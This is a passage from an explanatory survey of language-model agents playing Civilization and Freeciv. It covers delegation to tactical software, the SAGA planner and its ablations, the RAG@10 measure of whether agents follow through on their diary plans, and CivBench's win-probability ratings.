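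Chen and colleagues also write that their agents performed substantially better than those in CivRealm. Their outcomes were better, but CivRealm used a much older model in a different game, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of delegation. By 2026, Andrews and colleagues had agents that gave every order themselves in Civilization VI and won three of 23 games, so a newer model can sometimes win without other software to handle tactics. Nobody has yet run the same model in the same game with and without such software, which would show how much delegation helps.

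Delegation also makes failures harder to explain. If an attack fails, the model may have chosen a bad moment, VPAI may have fought badly, or the model may have misjudged the effect of its settings. Chen and colleagues accept that their benchmark measures skill with the controls as well as strategic judgment. They compare this to the situation of human decision-makers, who often can't control exactly how others carry out their plans. The comparison is fair, except that a general can ask a subordinate what went wrong.

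### What delegation saves and what it costs

Chen and colleagues put the cost of a game with GPT-OSS-120B at $0.86, close to the figure of about $0.93 that their average token counts and quoted prices give. They give no cost for GLM-4.6. They estimate that having the model direct each unit and city would have multiplied both the number of requests and the amount of text by at least ten.

The choice of model affects cost at least as much as the division of labour does. The 2026 benchmark used the same division with eight players per game. Before any discounts, a game cost about $0.65 with GPT-OSS-120B and about $51 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The higher figure is within the range that Andrews and colleagues paid for games in which the model gave all the orders.

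The greater drawback of delegation is that the model in the 2025 study could not itself declare war or propose a treaty. If a neighbour sent its army away for a few turns, the model could raise its boldness but might still miss the chance to attack. It also couldn't sue for peace in a war it was losing or offer a research agreement to a partner of its choice.

Chen and colleagues point out that this may cause the study to underestimate the models. It also limits what we can learn from the games about a model's intentions. When a civilization under GPT-OSS-120B attacked a neighbour, the model had set the persona, but VPAI had chosen whom to attack and when.

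## Setting goals and carrying them out over hundreds of turns

A strategy in these games works only if the agent keeps to it. An agent that decides on turn 30 to out-research its neighbours has to keep building libraries and picking the right technologies for a hundred turns or more. It also has to notice when the plan no longer makes sense. In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, Wilkinson counts both abilities as part of governing, and the two are in tension.

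### What makes a long plan hard

Because every goal draws on the same city production, urgent needs can keep delaying slow investments. A city that makes 5 points of production a turn needs 12 turns to build a 60-point library. If the agent sees an enemy patrol and trains two soldiers at 20 points each, the library is delayed by 8 turns. After three such alarms, the library takes 36 turns, although each response may have looked reasonable at the time.

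Jin and colleagues think language models are especially prone to this when they plan everything in a single answer. The models focus too much on an approaching army and too little on granaries and marketplaces, whose benefits come slowly.

The final score comes too late to correct the habit, and a single number doesn't show whether the late library mattered more than a badly placed city. The running score is often a poor guide too, and luck with the starting position doesn't fully explain why. Liu and colleagues also compared pairs of Freeciv games that began from the same position and whose final scores differed by at least six points. In 22 percent of these pairs, the game with the higher score between turns 50 and 69 finished with the lower final score.

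### One cycle of SAGA

Jin and colleagues designed SAGA, published in June 2026, to address these problems and the trouble language models have working out from coordinates who is near whom. SAGA runs many instances of one language model, each with its own instructions, and links them with rule-based code. It doesn't retrain the model.

At the start of each turn, the code builds a scene graph, a network of all visible cities and units. It links every unit to its nearest friendly city, nearby friendly pieces to each other, soldiers to the enemy cities they could attack, and enemy units far from home to whatever they might threaten. It then turns the links into short sentences. In an example from turn 42, the sentences for a group of settlers list Rome 7 tiles to the south, Athens 12 tiles to the southeast, a friendly warrior one tile to the east and a tribal village two tiles to the northeast.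 Each unit gets only the sentences about its own surroundings, so its description stays short as the empire grows.

The central planner starts from a summary that gives totals for each area of the game, a line on every city, progress towards current goals, directions for expansion and any active threats. It can then query the details of its cities, army or research up to five times in a row, for example to check what a city has built recently before giving it a new order. Sending the whole game state instead can exceed 15,000 tokens per step late in the game.

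The planner writes a plan with separate parts for city production, garrisons, civilian units, the field army, and government and taxes. Each city and unit has its own instance of the model, which turns the relevant part of the plan into one legal action. Technology and diplomacy follow longer-term goals instead, so an attack can change the army's orders without changing the research target.

This separation is loose, because one planner writes all five parts in one answer and more soldiers still have to come from city production. Some of the protection for slow investments comes from a rule in the city instructions against switching production once work has begun, unless there is an emergency or the current order is causing serious trouble.

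Every six turns, another instance reviews the game so far, marks each goal as a success, a failure or still in progress, and notes mistakes such as military spending that has crowded out buildings. A goal-setter then chooses an overall posture (expansion, consolidation, offense or survival) and sets new targets with deadlines. Jin and colleagues give the example of three settlers and two granaries within ten turns, and the Alphabet technology within seven. The agent can check such targets long before the final score is known.

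An emergency brings the review forward. The code declares an emergency when hostile soldiers are newly sighted within four tiles of a city, when a city falls, or when the agent first meets another player. It then waits at least five turns before declaring another, so that a lingering enemy doesn't make the agent replan every turn.

After the game, an analyst instance reads a condensed log and writes a post-mortem that links results to decisions, for instance attributing a military collapse on turn 107 to backward technology. Before the next game, a strategist instance combines up to four recent post-mortems into advice for the goal-setter. The post-mortem is the model's own explanation, and SAGA doesn't test it by replaying the game with the decision changed.

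Some of the strategy comes from expert advice that Jin and colleagues wrote into the model's instructions. They say the model can't do these jobs reliably without it. For instance, settlers who have moved for more than five turns without founding a city must found one at once.

### Ten games against five other planners

Jin and colleagues tested SAGA in Freeciv on a map of 23 by 23 tiles, against two built-in AI players as well as barbarians and pirates. They compared it with five other planning methods, playing ten games of up to 150 turns with each method on the same map. All the methods ran on ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8, and none learned between games in this test.

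| Method | How it plans | Score (p against SAGA) | Buildings (p against SAGA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | Digest, queries, separate plans, six-turn goals | 60.7 ± 14.0 | 16.3 ± 10.5 |
| CoS | Summarises earlier turns | 47.8 ± 20.3 (0.064) | 7.5 ± 5.6 (0.037) |
| HIMA | Merges proposals from three advisors | 43.7 ± 22.3 (0.096) | 3.2 ± 2.3 (<0.001) |
| Optimus-2 | Works through a queue of sub-goals | 41.5 ± 10.1 (0.004) | 1.9 ± 1.8 (<0.001) |
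| Mastaba | One advisor with a compact sketch of the game | 39.0 ± 14.2 (0.007) | 2.3 ± 2.6 (<0.001) |
| EpicStar | Looks up similar past situations | 35.4 ± 21.5 (0.003) | 4.1 ± 5.2 (0.001) |

The ± figures are standard deviations, which show how much results varied from game to game. SAGA's lead in total score is significant against Optimus-2, Mastaba and EpicStar, but not against CoS and HIMA. Its lead in buildings is significant against all five, but the evidence is weakest for the lead over CoS, which would not be significant under a stricter correction for all 30 comparisons that Jin and colleagues made.

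They also compare SAGA's scores head-to-head with those of CoS and HIMA, though the methods never played each other. They pair each of SAGA's ten games with each of the rival's ten and count a "win" when SAGA's score is higher. They report that SAGA wins 75 percent of the pairs with CoS and 72 percent with HIMA.

Buildings are a good sign of patience because they use production now and bring benefits later, and Freeciv's score doesn't count ordinary ones directly. But SAGA also had more cities. Dividing the averages gives about 1.8 buildings per city for SAGA, 1.4 for CoS and 0.4 for HIMA. Much of SAGA's lead over CoS in buildings comes from having more cities, while HIMA had nearly as many cities as SAGA but built very few buildings in them.

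SAGA also finished with the strongest army on average, scoring 59.3 against 35.9 for the next best. Army strength varied so much, however, that this lead was significant against only three rivals. The result complicates the explanation that the other planners neglected buildings because they put too much production into soldiers. The measure counts only units alive at the end, so those planners may have trained soldiers and lost them. SAGA may also have had more production overall.

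The comparison isn't perfectly even. Most of the five baselines come from other games, so Jin and colleagues rebuilt them all on SAGA's infrastructure. Their version of CoS kept only its latest summary, instead of the original's five, because longer histories didn't fit the token budget. SAGA's distance settings, by contrast, came from trial runs in Freeciv.

Jin and colleagues stress that SAGA's planning used 27 percent fewer output tokens than CoS's. But it used nearly twice as many input tokens, 258,000 a game against 132,000, so its total token use was about 30 percent higher. These counts exclude the instances that control individual cities and units.

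### A smaller model and an outside copy

SAGA still led with a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini. Over five games per method, it scored 51.2 ± 19.5, against 28.8 ± 16.3 for CoS and 27.4 ± 15.0 for HIMA.

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues ran a more independent test of SAGA. They rebuilt it with their own prompts and a small model, Qwen3-8B, and ran it from 45 starting positions in 120-turn Freeciv games. SAGA again came first among the agents that rely on prompting, but only narrowly, with 13.2 points to 11.7 for BaseLang and 11.3 for Mastaba. The interface rejected 41.6 percent of SAGA's decisions as invalid. The narrow lead doesn't refute the earlier result, because the new prompts probably left out much of the original's expert advice and a small model may not follow SAGA's elaborate instructions well.

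Reinforcement learning made a much bigger difference, raising the same small model's score to 23.2 with only the final score as its reward. An agent can thus learn from a score it receives only at the end of a game, if it plays enough games. The training schedule comes to about 3,000 games, three quarters of them started partway through, whereas SAGA tries to learn by reading about a handful of games.

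### Removing one part at a time

Jin and colleagues also ran SAGA without some of its parts, ten games for each version.

| Version | Score | Technologies | Military strength | Cities | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAGA | 60.7 ± 14.0 | 13.4 | 59.3 | 8.9 | 16.3 |
| No scene graph | 45.3 ± 9.8 | 12.3 | 38.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| No query tools | 30.9 ± 9.5 | 9.4 | 30.0 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| No six-turn review and goals | 45.1 ± 8.6 | 5.9 | 67.5 | 9.4 | 5.9 |

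The drops in score are about three to six times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less clear what each drop means.

Without query tools, SAGA did worse than all five rivals, but this doesn't show that good strategy depends on querying. Jin and colleagues designed the rest of SAGA for a planner that could look things up, so removing the tools left the planner with dense text it wasn't designed to handle.

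The version without a scene graph received a raw dump of the game state, which replaced the helpful sentences with a lot of clutter. The planner's input rose from 258,000 to 301,000 tokens. The experiment can't separate the effect of losing the sentences from the effect of adding the clutter.

Removing the six-turn review cut buildings by almost two thirds but left the agent with slightly more cities and soldiers than before. This is the best evidence that explicit goals keep the agent from abandoning slow investments. Jin and colleagues saw the planner drop lines of research halfway and switch production before buildings were finished. Technology also collapsed, but this is weaker evidence because the research controller normally follows the six-turn goals and had none to follow without the review.

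Jin and colleagues argue that separate plans keep emergencies from disrupting investment, but they didn't test this against a version of SAGA that differed only in writing one combined plan. HIMA combines its plans and built little, but it differs from SAGA in many other ways, so combining plans may not be the reason.

### Learning from one game to the next

In a further test, Jin and colleagues gave every method the same post-mortems and strategic advice and had it play five games in a row. From the first game to the fifth, SAGA's score rose from 57 to 90, HIMA's from 31 to 81 and CoS's from 35 to 80, while EpicStar's fell from 23 to 17. SAGA led throughout, and the other methods' scores fluctuated between games.

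The paper reports no standard deviations for these scores. If each score is from a single game, any one of the gains could be partly luck, since the standard deviation in the main test was 14 for SAGA and more than 20 for CoS and HIMA. Luck is less likely to explain all three gains, especially since SAGA also did better in its fifth game than in its first on each of four maps.

The gains don't support Jin and colleagues' further claim that a planner needs SAGA's structure to use the lessons. HIMA and CoS improved more than SAGA did and closed much of the gap. They had more room to improve, but they evidently made some use of the lessons.

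It is also unclear how general the lessons are. The games in the main chain all took place on one map, and the other chains also seem to have each stayed on a single map. An agent could improve by learning that settling early is good, or by learning that a particular neighbour attacks from the north. Telling these apart would require testing advice written on one map in games on another.

EpicStar's decline may be due to how its memory works. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) introduced it for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. The Freeciv version stores up to 200 past situations and retrieves the three worded most like the current one. Two Freeciv positions can share most of their words and still call for opposite decisions. Jin and colleagues blame this kind of retrieval for the poor result. CivAgent, the Unciv agent of Wang and colleagues,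 keeps the latest 20 lines of dialogue and actions in full, along with longer-term reflections on recent decisions and how well its skills worked. Written lessons have also helped in other kinds of games. In *Agents of Change* (2025), agents that revised their own prompts and code between games of Settlers of Catan, a board game of trading and building, consistently beat versions that stayed the same.

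Good advice improves play only if the model can follow it. Jin and colleagues ran another five-game chain with GPT-4o-mini on a poor map of desert, swamp and ocean. SAGA scored 31, 37, 61, 37 and 35. In the third game it adopted monarchy and put up nineteen buildings. In the next two it returned to despotism and trained too many soldiers, and its technology count fell from 14 to 8 and then 5. The post-mortems correctly identified the problem each time, but the planner repeated the mistake even when given that advice.

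### Scoring a promise in a diary

Andrews and colleagues measured this kind of gap directly in Civilization VI. They used the plans in the agents' turn diaries, which the agents can reread later with a tool. RAG@10, short for Reflection–Action Gap over ten turns, is the share of the commitments in these plans that an agent then carries out:

RAG@10 = (Y + 0.5 × P) ÷ all commitments

Y is the number of commitments carried out within ten turns, and P is the number partly carried out. A higher figure means a smaller gap, despite the name.

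The Scythian agent's diary for turn 87 illustrates the scoring. The agent planned to finish off the barbarian and move its settlers east on turn 88, then found a city at tile (15, 25) on turn 89. Each of these three commitments is worth one point, so founding the city counts no more than moving the settlers towards it. The city is a clear commitment because it specifies an action and a place. It earns the full point if it stands there by turn 97, even though the agent may be eight turns late. If the settlers are on the site but haven't founded the city, a labeller might call that partial and give half a point. If they have gone elsewhere, the commitment earns nothing. If the agent killed the barbarian and moved the settlers but earned only half a point for the city, the entry would score 2.5 out of 3, or 83 percent.

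| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.6% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 65.8% | 68.4% |
| All three | 40.8% | 57.7% | 63.4% |

RAG@10 ranged from 48.2 to 65.8 percent in these games from April 2026. Slowness explains only a small part of the shortfall, because doubling the window from ten to twenty turns adds less than six points overall. After twenty turns, the agents had carried out 18.3 percent of the commitments only partly and 27.5 percent not at all.

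The sample is too small to rank the models. It covers 142 commitments from 27 diary entries in 13 games, and Andrews and colleagues did not choose the entries at random. The published percentages are consistent with 55 commitments for Claude, 68 for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Gemini. With 19 commitments, one would change Gemini's score by about five percentage points.

Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out the commitments and labelled them. One of the researchers independently labelled 100 of them and agreed with Haiku on 92, so the labelling is probably not the main weakness, although Haiku belongs to the same family as one of the players.

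Agents also drop their own plans outside strategy games. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans for web browsing, programming and simulated household tasks, then carry them out one action at a time. On three of the four benchmarks, the agents completed every step of their plan in order in only 12 to 45 percent of runs, depending on the model, compared with 42 to 68 percent on the fourth. (The abstract gives the lower range as 22 to 45 percent, but the paper's results include a figure of 12.1.) Agents completed long plans in order much less often. With Qwen3.6-35B on one web benchmark, the share was 62 percent for the shortest plans and 4 percent for plans of more than ten steps.

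Some of that decline occurs because longer plans have more steps that can fail. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of carrying out each step, it completes a three-step plan 73 percent of the time and a twelve-step plan 28 percent of the time. RAG@10 avoids this effect by scoring each commitment separately, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that carrying out a plan is a separate skill, and that models will make mistakes over a long run even with a perfect plan and all the knowledge they need.

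### Failure or change of mind

Dropping a commitment may be sensible. If a horseman appears beside the tile where Scythia wanted its city, the agent should probably keep its settlers away. RAG@10 would still score that commitment zero, as if the agent had forgotten the city. Andrews and colleagues say that the metric can't distinguish poor follow-through from sensible replanning.

The three published examples of unexecuted commitments suggest that some are lapses and others result from changed circumstances. "Check victory progress" takes a single tool call, no rival can prevent it, and it is rarely a bad idea, so dropping it looks like a lapse. "Found second city" is harder to judge, because the settlers may have died or a rival may have taken the land. If the agent simply forgot, that would be one of the most damaging mistakes in the early game. "Build campuses in new cities" (a campus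 is a science district) depends on having new cities and on those cities not needing something else more urgently.

Philosophers and computer scientists worked on the problem of when an agent should reconsider its plans long before language models. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* builds on a 1980s design by Michael Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack. An agent of this kind ignores options that conflict with its current plan, so it doesn't have to weigh everything again each turn, though it must still consider some of them. Cariani separates reopening a question from the later step of deciding whether to change the plan. An agent that reconsiders its city site has done nothing wrong whether it keeps the site or moves.

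Deciding whether to reconsider a goal has to take little effort, or the agent might as well deliberate from scratch every time. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option looks valuable enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. Under an older, stricter rule, the agent keeps a goal until it has achieved it or believes it impossible. If Scythia finds a much better tile next to the one it is trying for, it should keep trying for the original tile under the older rule, but under Cariani's, a quick look at the better tile's rivers and resources could be reason enough to reconsider.

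In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested such policies in a simplified Tileworld, a grid on which an agent fills holes for points while the grid changes around it. They found that ignoring conflicting options can help, though how much depends on the environment.

SAGA has a policy of this kind, though Jin and colleagues don't describe it in these terms. It keeps its goals for six turns and reviews them early only if one of a few quick checks detects a danger or a new contact, such as enemy soldiers within four tiles. An opportunity, like a neighbour's undefended city, has to wait for the next review. The instructions also favour persistence by requiring an "urgent retry" after a failed goal. Retrying helps if the agent forgot to build a granary, but could waste settlers on a site that a rival already holds.

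*Empty Commitments* (2026) separates promises that an agent could keep but doesn't from those it never had the means to keep. If an agent plans a city at (15, 25) but the game's rules forbid it because another city is too close, the agent made a bad plan, which is different from forgetting the plan or wisely dropping it. RAG@10 gives a zero in all three cases.

The results of the games don't show which kind is most common. Claude had the lowest RAG@10 and won two of the three victories, while GPT-5.4 had a much higher score and lost all eight of its games. With so few games, this could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to treat a high score as a sign of good play. Oota and colleagues found that agents succeeded more often when software made them follow the type of plan they had chosen. On the household tasks, success rose from 48 to 92 percent, but the best method there also tried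 several plans and kept the most promising result, so faithful execution can't explain the whole increase.

The agent could list its open commitments in the diary each turn and mark any it was giving up, with a reason. Researchers could then tell a commitment that disappeared without explanation from one the agent dropped because of a horseman. The agent might invent a reason afterwards, but the log would show whether there had been a horseman. To test whether dropping a plan did harm, researchers could reload the game from the turn of the diary entry and play the next twenty turns several times, letting the agent change its mind in some runs and holding it to its plan in others. The Civilization VI tools already include saving and loading, and twenty turns should take far less computation than a full game.

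## Measuring who is ahead before the game ends

An eight-player game of Civilization V lasts hundreds of turns and produces one winner. If all eight players are equally good, each has a 12.5 percent chance of winning. Over 28 games, each would win 3.5 on average, and between one and seven about 96 percent of the time. A player twice as likely to win would average seven, so a player who wins seven of 28 games could be better than the others or just lucky.

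Playing more games is slow because each takes about a day of computing time, and it is expensive with some models. For the same reason, Andrews and colleagues couldn't rank their Civilization VI agents by wins. Win counts also leave out most of what happened in a game. A player two turns from launching a spaceship scores the same zero as one whose last city fell on turn 90.

CivBench (Civ V), which Chen and colleagues published in April 2026, rates agents using estimates, made on every turn, of each player's chance of winning.

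### What the score leaves out

Civilization V gives each player a running score that favours conquerors. A player in the forum thread *Score calculation* says the number of cities and the level of technology are major factors, and describes a rival whose twelve cities gave it double anyone else's score. Capturing cities raises the score and brings a domination victory closer, but a player heading for a cultural or diplomatic victory may need only a few cities.

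L. Vern's forum thread *650 AI Game 4UC Stats / Analysis* (2024), which Chen and colleagues cite, reports on 650 eight-player games between built-in AI players. The games used Vox Populi with an add-on that gives each civilization more unique units and buildings. Only about 7 percent of the wins in the published table came from domination, so a measure that works mainly for domination would miss most of the winners.

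*650 AI Game 4UC Stats / Analysis* gives the correlation between winners' final scores and the way they won as 0.71 for domination, 0.07 for science, −0.20 for diplomacy and −0.30 for culture. The negative figures mean that diplomatic and cultural winners tended to have lower scores than other winners, not that a low score helps a player win in those ways.

When losing players are included, score correlated positively with winning for every type of victory: 0.31 for domination, 0.32 for science, 0.19 for diplomacy and 0.18 for culture. The domination figure would probably be higher if such wins were more common, because a correlation with a rare event can't get very large. Score therefore gives some information about peaceful victories, but a player can be close to one without having an unusually high score.

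### Estimating the chance of winning

CivBench (Civ V) runs on Chen and colleagues' Vox Deorum, so VPAI again handles the tactics. Each turn, software records 23 features of every player's position, including technology, food, cities, votes in the World Congress, military strength, wars and score. Many of these are comparisons, such as the technology gap, which is 6 for a player who lacks six of the leader's technologies.

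Chen and colleagues then trained several statistical models, which they call estimators, to predict the winner from these features. They used 551 finished games: 307 with language models, 194 with only VPAI players and 50 with the "Null" player described below. Every turn can serve as a training example because the researchers know who won each game.

The simplest trained estimator is a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features. Its largest weight, −0.69, is for the technology gap. Falling one standard deviation further behind in technology multiplies a player's estimated odds of winning by e^−0.69, or about a half, all else equal. Falling behind in policies and being in more wars also lower the estimate. Other weights are harder to interpret. For example, a larger share of the world's science output slightly lowers the estimate, probably because the features overlap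 and the technology gap already captures most of the benefit of science.

Chen and colleagues chose a small neural network, AttentionMLP, for their main results. It reads all the players' features together and gives each player a number u, which it converts into a chance of winning:

chance for player i = e^(uᵢ) ÷ (e^(u₁) + e^(u₂) + … + e^(u₈))

The eight chances always add up to 100 percent, so one player's estimate can rise only if another's falls.

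The researchers tested the estimators by splitting the games into five groups, training on four and predicting the fifth, then repeating this for each group. Keeping each game within one group matters because turns 200 and 201 of the same game are almost identical, so an estimator trained on one would have an unfair advantage in predicting the other. In a harder test, they separated the games with language models from those without.

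| Estimator | AUC | Log loss | Log loss in the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone an equal chance | 0.500 | 0.377 | 0.377 |
| In-game score only | 0.825 | 0.291 | 0.297 |
| Logistic regression | 0.841 | 0.280 | 0.290 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.856 | 0.270 | 0.282 |
| AttentionMLP | 0.865 | 0.260 | 0.278 |

AUC is the chance that an estimator ranks a randomly chosen winner's position above a randomly chosen loser's. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes, and lower is better. Giving the eventual winner a 60 percent chance of winning gives a log loss of 0.51 for that player, while a 10 percent chance gives 2.30.

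On average, an estimator using score alone achieved almost three quarters of AttentionMLP's improvement over assuming equal chances, but it was weak in games won by means other than domination. AttentionMLP's accuracy was more even across types of victory. All the estimators improved as games went on and the outcome became clearer.

### From estimates to one result per game

For each player, Chen and colleagues average the estimates over the whole game and give later turns more weight:

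average = sum of (progress × estimated chance) ÷ sum of progress

Progress runs from 0 at the start of the game to 1 at the end. Three quarters of the total weight falls in the second half, when the estimates are more accurate. This weighting is a compromise between equal weights, which would give too much influence to early estimates that are close to guesses, and counting only the last few turns, which would show little more than who won.

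Suppose Egypt and Korea have these estimates at three points in a game, with the other six players sharing the rest:

| Progress | Egypt | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Weighted average | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Egypt's weighted average is (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.60) ÷ (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.9), or 0.66 ÷ 1.6, which is about 0.41. A plain average would be 0.30. Dividing each player's weighted average by the highest in the game then gives a relative standing of 1 for Korea, 0.99 for Egypt, and 0.12 for a player who averaged 0.05.

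The standings before a game ends can put the wrong player first, for example if Egypt is behind but then launches its spaceship and wins. Chen and colleagues correct the standings in such cases to match the actual winner. They needed to do this in 146 of the 551 games, or 26.5 percent. Without the correction, the ten highest-rated players keep their ranks, and a few players lower down swap places with their neighbours.

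A mismatch of this kind isn't necessarily an error, because a player can lead for most of a game and then lose. But the choice of features may contribute to the mismatch. CivBench (Civ V) logs progress towards each type of victory every turn, yet the 23 features don't include spaceship parts or captured capitals. A player with a nearly finished spaceship can therefore look much like one with the same technology who hasn't started building.

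Another adjustment accounts for which civilizations the players drew. In L. Vern's games, Siam won 27.4 percent of the time and Spain 0.8 percent, although built-in AI players controlled both. Chen and colleagues assigned civilizations at random but not in equal numbers, so one agent could have drawn more strong ones than another. The adjustment uses a regression to estimate each civilization's average effect on relative standing, then removes that effect. Without this step, some agents would move two or three places in the ranking.

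### What a rating gap means

The adjusted standings put the players of each game in order. Eight players form 28 pairs, so a game yields 28 comparisons, whereas knowing only the winner yields seven. Chen and colleagues combine the comparisons in a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength γ and assumes that

chance that A does better than B = γ(A) ÷ (γ(A) + γ(B))

The model then finds the agent strengths that best fit all the results. Like chess ratings, it can compare two agents that never played each other if they have faced the same opponents.

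Ratings usually put these strengths on the Elo scale from chess, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in strength. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, use this conversion for Google DeepMind and Kaggle's continuing tests of language models in ten games. Chen and colleagues call their ratings Elo and set VPAI at 1500, but they don't state how many points correspond to a given difference in strength. On the usual scale:

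chance that A does better than B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

The highest-rated agent, Kimi-K2.5 with briefings, has 1503 points, and the Null player has 1339. That 164-point gap corresponds to a 72 percent chance that Kimi has the higher adjusted standing when both play in the same game. It is not Kimi's chance of winning an eight-player game.

### Fourteen agents, VPAI and a player with no strategy

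The 307 games involved seven models: GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Qwen-3.5, MiniMax-M2.5, Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model played in two versions, for a total of fourteen agents. The "Simple" version read the full game report every turn, and the "Briefed" version read summaries of parts of it. Most games combined two or three models, in both versions, with two or four VPAI players.

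The Null player provides a lower limit. Each turn, software resets Null's strategic settings to neutral values and chooses its technologies and policies at random. VPAI still picks a victory to aim for, but this choice affects only some of Null's diplomacy. VPAI also still moves Null's units and runs its cities, so Null's tactics are competent even though it has no strategy.

| Player | Rating | Chance of doing better than VPAI, on the usual scale |
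|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5, Briefed | 1503 | 50% |
| VPAI | 1500 | (baseline) |
| Sonnet 4.5, Simple | 1497 | 50% |
| Qwen-3.5, Briefed | 1496 | 49% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, Briefed | 1491 | 49% |
| Kimi-K2.5, Simple | 1436 | 41% |
| Qwen-3.5, Simple | 1421 | 39% |
| Sonnet 4.5, Briefed | 1398 | 36% |
| Null | 1339 | 28% |

Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between VPAI and four of the agents, and no agent that reliably beat it overall. All fourteen agents rated above Null, so the models' choices gave better results than random ones. Null still does better than VPAI 28 percent of the time on the usual scale, so random research and neutral settings are a serious handicap, but one that good tactical software can sometimes overcome.

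The ratings compare Null with the language models indirectly, through their common opponent, VPAI. Null played all 50 of its games against VPAI, and the models played VPAI in other games.

### Briefings from a weaker model

Comparing the two versions of each model tests whether a strong model plays better when a cheaper one summarizes most of the report. In the Briefed version, GPT-OSS-120B summarizes the sections on cities, armies and recent events. One instance writes the whole summary unless the list of events exceeds 5,000 characters, in which case three instances write separate briefings on military matters, the economy and diplomacy.

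The briefers receive a briefing from about five turns earlier so they can point out changes. They must report only facts, without predictions or recommendations. The main model still receives an overview of the game and can tell a briefer what to focus on next turn. If Songhai seemed threatening, for instance, the main model could tell the military briefer to track Songhai's army.

Briefings raised Kimi-K2.5 by 67 points and Qwen-3.5 by 75, lowered Sonnet 4.5 by 99, and changed MiniMax little. On the usual scale, this means that a model with briefings would do better than the same model without them about 60 percent of the time for Kimi and 36 percent of the time for Sonnet.

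The effect was large enough to change the ranking of three models. With full reports, Sonnet was first, Kimi second and Qwen third. With briefings, Sonnet dropped to last and Kimi stayed ahead of Qwen. Testing only one version could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about which model is the best strategist.

Nobody knows why the models responded so differently. Kimi's own input fell from 13.8 million to 7.5 million tokens a game, so it may have benefited from having less to read. But Sonnet did worse even though its input fell more steeply, from 12.4 million to 5.3 million, so shorter input can't be the whole explanation. Sonnet may have been better at picking out details that the briefers dropped. Models that gave their briefers more instructions tended to benefit more, but Sonnet gave plenty and didn't benefit.

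Researchers could test why Sonnet's rating fell by having it write its own briefings. If its rating recovered, the weaker model's summaries were probably the cause. If it didn't, Sonnet probably needs the original details or does worse with this briefing format, whichever model writes it.

Briefings also saved money, because the briefer, GPT-OSS-120B, is so cheap. Before discounts, a game with Kimi cost about $6.90 with briefings, including the briefers, and $8.20 without. Kimi also played better with briefings. They saved $15 a game with Sonnet but made it much weaker.

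### Armies in a snapshot

Chen and colleagues tested which features AttentionMLP relies on by shuffling one group at a time and measuring how much worse its predictions became. Growth, score and influence (votes, allied city-states and friendly relations) all mattered. War features, such as military strength and the number of current wars, mattered little, even in games that were won by domination.

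Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for this finding, both consistent with armies helping a player conquer the world: score already reflects much of a conqueror's advantage, and the estimator uses data from only one turn at a time. If two players each have an army of strength 100, the estimator gets the same number for both, even if one army has doubled in the last twenty turns and the other has halved. The estimates will probably reflect the difference once cities change hands, but the decisive battle may be over by then.

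A good attack, or a timely defence that prevented a loss, could thus go unrewarded for many turns. An estimator that took the last twenty or thirty turns together as input could detect armies growing and shrinking. Chen and colleagues propose work of this kind.

The paper also reports that different estimators rank the agents similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.925. The estimators could still share a mistake that this comparison would miss, because they learned from the same games and mostly the same features.

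One such mistake could be overrating agents that build strong positions and then fail to use them. The estimators use a player's position but not the player's identity. If VPAI usually wins from a certain position and a language model usually does not, the estimate will be too high for the language model. The correction for actual winners helps in only some of these games. A direct check would be to take positions with the same estimated chance of winning, say 40 percent, and count how often each agent won from them.

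### Uneven matchups and 28 games

A budget of about $10,500 for model fees and the limited availability of some models shaped the schedule. The combination of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi accounts for 93 of the 307 games. Sonnet played only 28, against GLM, GPT-OSS-120B and VPAI. It never met Kimi or Qwen, so the ranking among Sonnet, Kimi and Qwen also relies on shared opponents.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that A's advantage over B stays the same whoever else is playing. This assumption matters more in an eight-player game than in chess, because how well A does against B can depend on the other players. If C attacks whichever neighbour has the smaller army, a peaceful agent may do well in games without C and badly in games with it.

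The two versions of Sonnet may have suffered from something like this. They always played in the same games, and both pursued science very heavily in nearly 90 percent of them. Chen and colleagues note that they lowered each other's chances, so either version might have done better against fewer scientific rivals.

The published p-value for Sonnet's Simple version implies a margin of error of about 40 points. Its rating is 1497, so its true rating could be anywhere from roughly 1460 to 1535, or from clearly weaker than VPAI to clearly stronger. Kimi's Briefed version, which played 167 games, has a margin of about 15 points.

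Even these margins may be too narrow. Each game gives an agent seven comparisons, but their results tend to agree, since an agent that loses its capital early will probably fall behind everyone. If the calculation treats them as seven independent results, it overstates how much information each game provides. Chen and colleagues don't say how they handled this. Drawing whole games at random from the data many times, and recalculating the ratings each time, would give a more realistic margin.

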